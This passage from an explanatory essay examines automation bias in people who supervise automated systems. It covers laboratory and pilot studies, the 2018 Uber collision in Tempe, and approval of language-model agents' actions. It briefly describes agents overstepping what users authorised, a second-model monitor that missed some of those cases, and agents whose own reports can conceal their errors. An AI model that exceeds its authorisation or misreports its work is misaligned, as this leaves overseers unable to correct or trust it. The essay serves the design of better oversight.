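| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka calls missing an event an *omission error* and following a wrong instruction a *commission error*. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one followed none of the six, and 23% followed them all.

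The aid still raised the total score. It led to about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and, by subtraction, about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid would have been harmful overall if each of those 6 errors were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error. An operator therefore can't judge a supervised system by its average accuracy if its rare failures are more dangerous.

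On average, these students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, although it was right 94% of the time. Persuading supervisors that a system is fallible may therefore change little.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator in 1998, because students in a laboratory have little at stake. At one point the cockpit computer falsely warned of an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. The pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Bruner and Postman's students had similarly mistaken altered playing cards for ordinary ones. Telling pilots in advance that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been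 more careful pilots.

### Wandering thoughts and differences between people

The students in Skitka's study steered no better with the aid than without it, and they found the work just as hard. If the aid saved them any attention, they did not visibly use it on the remaining tasks.

People who supervise an automated system may spend some of their freed attention on unrelated thoughts. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which pilots flew simulated approaches to an airport. The researchers interrupted them at set times to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots thought more often about unrelated matters, when they could have been planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues note that people who rely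 on a system may let their minds wander, or people whose minds wander may come to rely on it.

People also differ in how closely they intend to watch. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation, then asked how often they would check various systems in imagined situations. The correlation between the attitudes and the imagined lack of checking was −0.42, so the attitudes account for about 18% of the variation in imagined checking. Merritt and colleagues did not observe anyone monitoring a real system, so the questionnaire is a weak basis for choosing supervisors.

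### Whether the supervisor is to blame

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove "complacency," which suggests that the supervisor was careless. A supervisor with many things to watch should look less often at the ones that seldom go wrong, and will miss some failures even with the best possible schedule. If the dispatcher glances at each of the 20 robots once a minute and an error message stays on the screen for 15 seconds, the dispatcher will see about a quarter of the messages. To see them all, the dispatcher would need fewer robots or messages that stay on the screen longer.

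On this view, researchers should first work out how often the person ought to look, then compare this with how often they did. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made this comparison using earlier experimental data. According to the model, the best monitoring schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than the best schedule, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor performance, their monitoring should have become less efficient.

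Other researchers responded by measuring checks directly, so that they did not have to infer complacency from the missed failure it is supposed to explain. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many the person looked at. People checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least.

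Moray and Inagaki's defence works better for omission errors than for commission errors. A dispatcher can't watch 20 cameras at once, but a robot's request shows which picture to open. Even then, someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may not have time to open every picture. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues more generally that no one can be perfectly vigilant. If so, an operator who relies on perfect vigilance has made a design error, whatever the supervisor does.

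### The collision in Tempe

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test vehicle fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

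According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not predict in time that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

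About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent emergency braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to respond to real hazards. Because of the delay, the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

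The driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars.

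The case differs somewhat from the laboratory experiments, because the driver's phone was not a competing duty. But her job was to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, and the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study lost focus in similar conditions. Restoring the second person might not have been enough. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. A colleague in the next seat would still have made it awkward for the driver to watch television.

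Some drivers supervise actively. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, who often took over because they expected the car to fail. The car also switched the automation off when it detected that the driver wasn't paying enough attention. Earlier research that Nordhoff cites found that some users manipulated the steering wheel to appear attentive, so these attention checks can fail too. Nordhoff recruited through online communities of Tesla owners, who may watch their cars more closely than most drivers do, and the drivers couldn't report failures they never noticed.

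### People who approve a language-model agent's actions

There is less evidence about people who supervise language-model agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out, but people also easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible. A missing step is hard to notice in a neat list and may become obvious only when the next step fails.

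In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Users may have approved out of habit, or nearly all the requests may have been reasonable. If 20 of 1,000 requests were wrong, someone who approved 93% would refuse 70, which could include all 20 wrong ones or none. To find out how many wrong requests users caught, researchers would have to know which requests were wrong, as Skitka did.

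*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with closer watching, which would be sensible. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

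### When the agent writes the report

A supervisor who sees only the agent's own account may share its error. Suppose the robots request 1,000 detours, and in 100 cases the camera software has mistaken a shadow for a barrier. Every message reads "barrier detected, six-minute detour", so a dispatcher who has only the messages can't tell which 100 are false. A dispatcher who also sees the pictures and recognises 80% of the shadows can prevent 80 needless detours. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* lacked such independent evidence when they plotted the ship's position from the same receiver that was steering it.

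A language-model agent's explanation can be more misleading than a fixed message, because the agent writes it from the same context that produced the mistake. The agent that walked past its turn in the snow would probably have reported that it had not reached the turn yet, and a supervisor might have believed it. A report that nothing is wrong may deserve extra suspicion. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a patient's case is normal. It adds that a usually reliable system may remain just as confident when it meets a case unlike those in its training.

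Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a software supervisor. In the mode it described in March 2026, a second model decides whether Claude Code may take an action. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither can influence its decision. On a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it still missed 17%. Without the tool results, the second model can judge whether the user authorised an action, but it often can't tell whether the plan still fits the facts.

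### Remedies for supervisors

People need independent evidence in view, but they may still not use it. Skitka's students did not always use the accurate gauges in front of them. Merritt and colleagues cite two studies in which moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly overlook it, did not eliminate complacency.

A display could instead list the plan's assumptions beside current observations. For the footbridge, it might show "bridge open, according to the city's list at 6 a.m." next to the latest camera picture. The dispatcher would then have a specific assumption to check, much as PLANEX did when it tested its kernels. This display appears to be untested with supervisors of learned agents, but a related experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) suggests that the order of information matters. They tested designs that made people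 think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide first. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they received the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A dispatcher could similarly judge from the picture whether the bridge is closed before reading the robot's request.

Showing supervisors an agent's known failures seems to help more than only warning them. Bahner and colleagues let some participants experience a few of an automated aid's errors during training, and they later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In the study of pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

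Supervisors could keep practicing on the job if the operator mixed a few deliberately wrong requests in with the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. This would also measure how many errors each supervisor catches. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and the software must block any the supervisor approves. If planted errors are too common, the supervisor may start refusing good requests.

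Occasionally returning the task to the person can also help. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people 10 minutes of manual control in the middle of a long period of monitoring. Afterwards, they detected significantly more automation failures than people whose task had stayed automated. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts over weeks of work. A dispatcher could steer one robot for 10 minutes of every shift. Someone who supervises a coding agent could fix an occasional bug by hand, but a user who can't program couldn't do this.

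Sending fewer requests gives the supervisor more time for each. Suppose the robots send 600 requests a day, 6 of them wrong, and the dispatcher has two hours to review them, or 12 seconds per request. If the dispatcher catches 20% of the errors at that speed, he or she stops about one wrong request a day. Now suppose a program approves easily reversible requests and passes on only 60, including 5 of the 6 wrong ones. The dispatcher has two minutes for each and, at a catch rate of 80%, stops 4. The program approves the sixth wrong request without the dispatcher seeing it, so this works only if the program is good at recognising which requests are harmless.

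The filter also raises the share of wrong requests from 1% to about 8%. The higher share may itself improve detection, since Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which people noticed frequent signals more reliably than rare ones. Too many false alarms have the opposite effect. Parasuraman and Riley use the term *disuse* for neglecting automation or switching it off, which people commonly do because its alarms are so often false. They trace many false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition was, the same mistake as believing every barrier report when only 2% of bridges are closed.

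A request also has to arrive while the supervisor can still act on it. A good time for the delivery robot to ask is at the last junction before the bridge, where the entrance is already in the camera's view and the robot can still take either street. The safety driver in Tempe got her warning too late for even an attentive person to brake.
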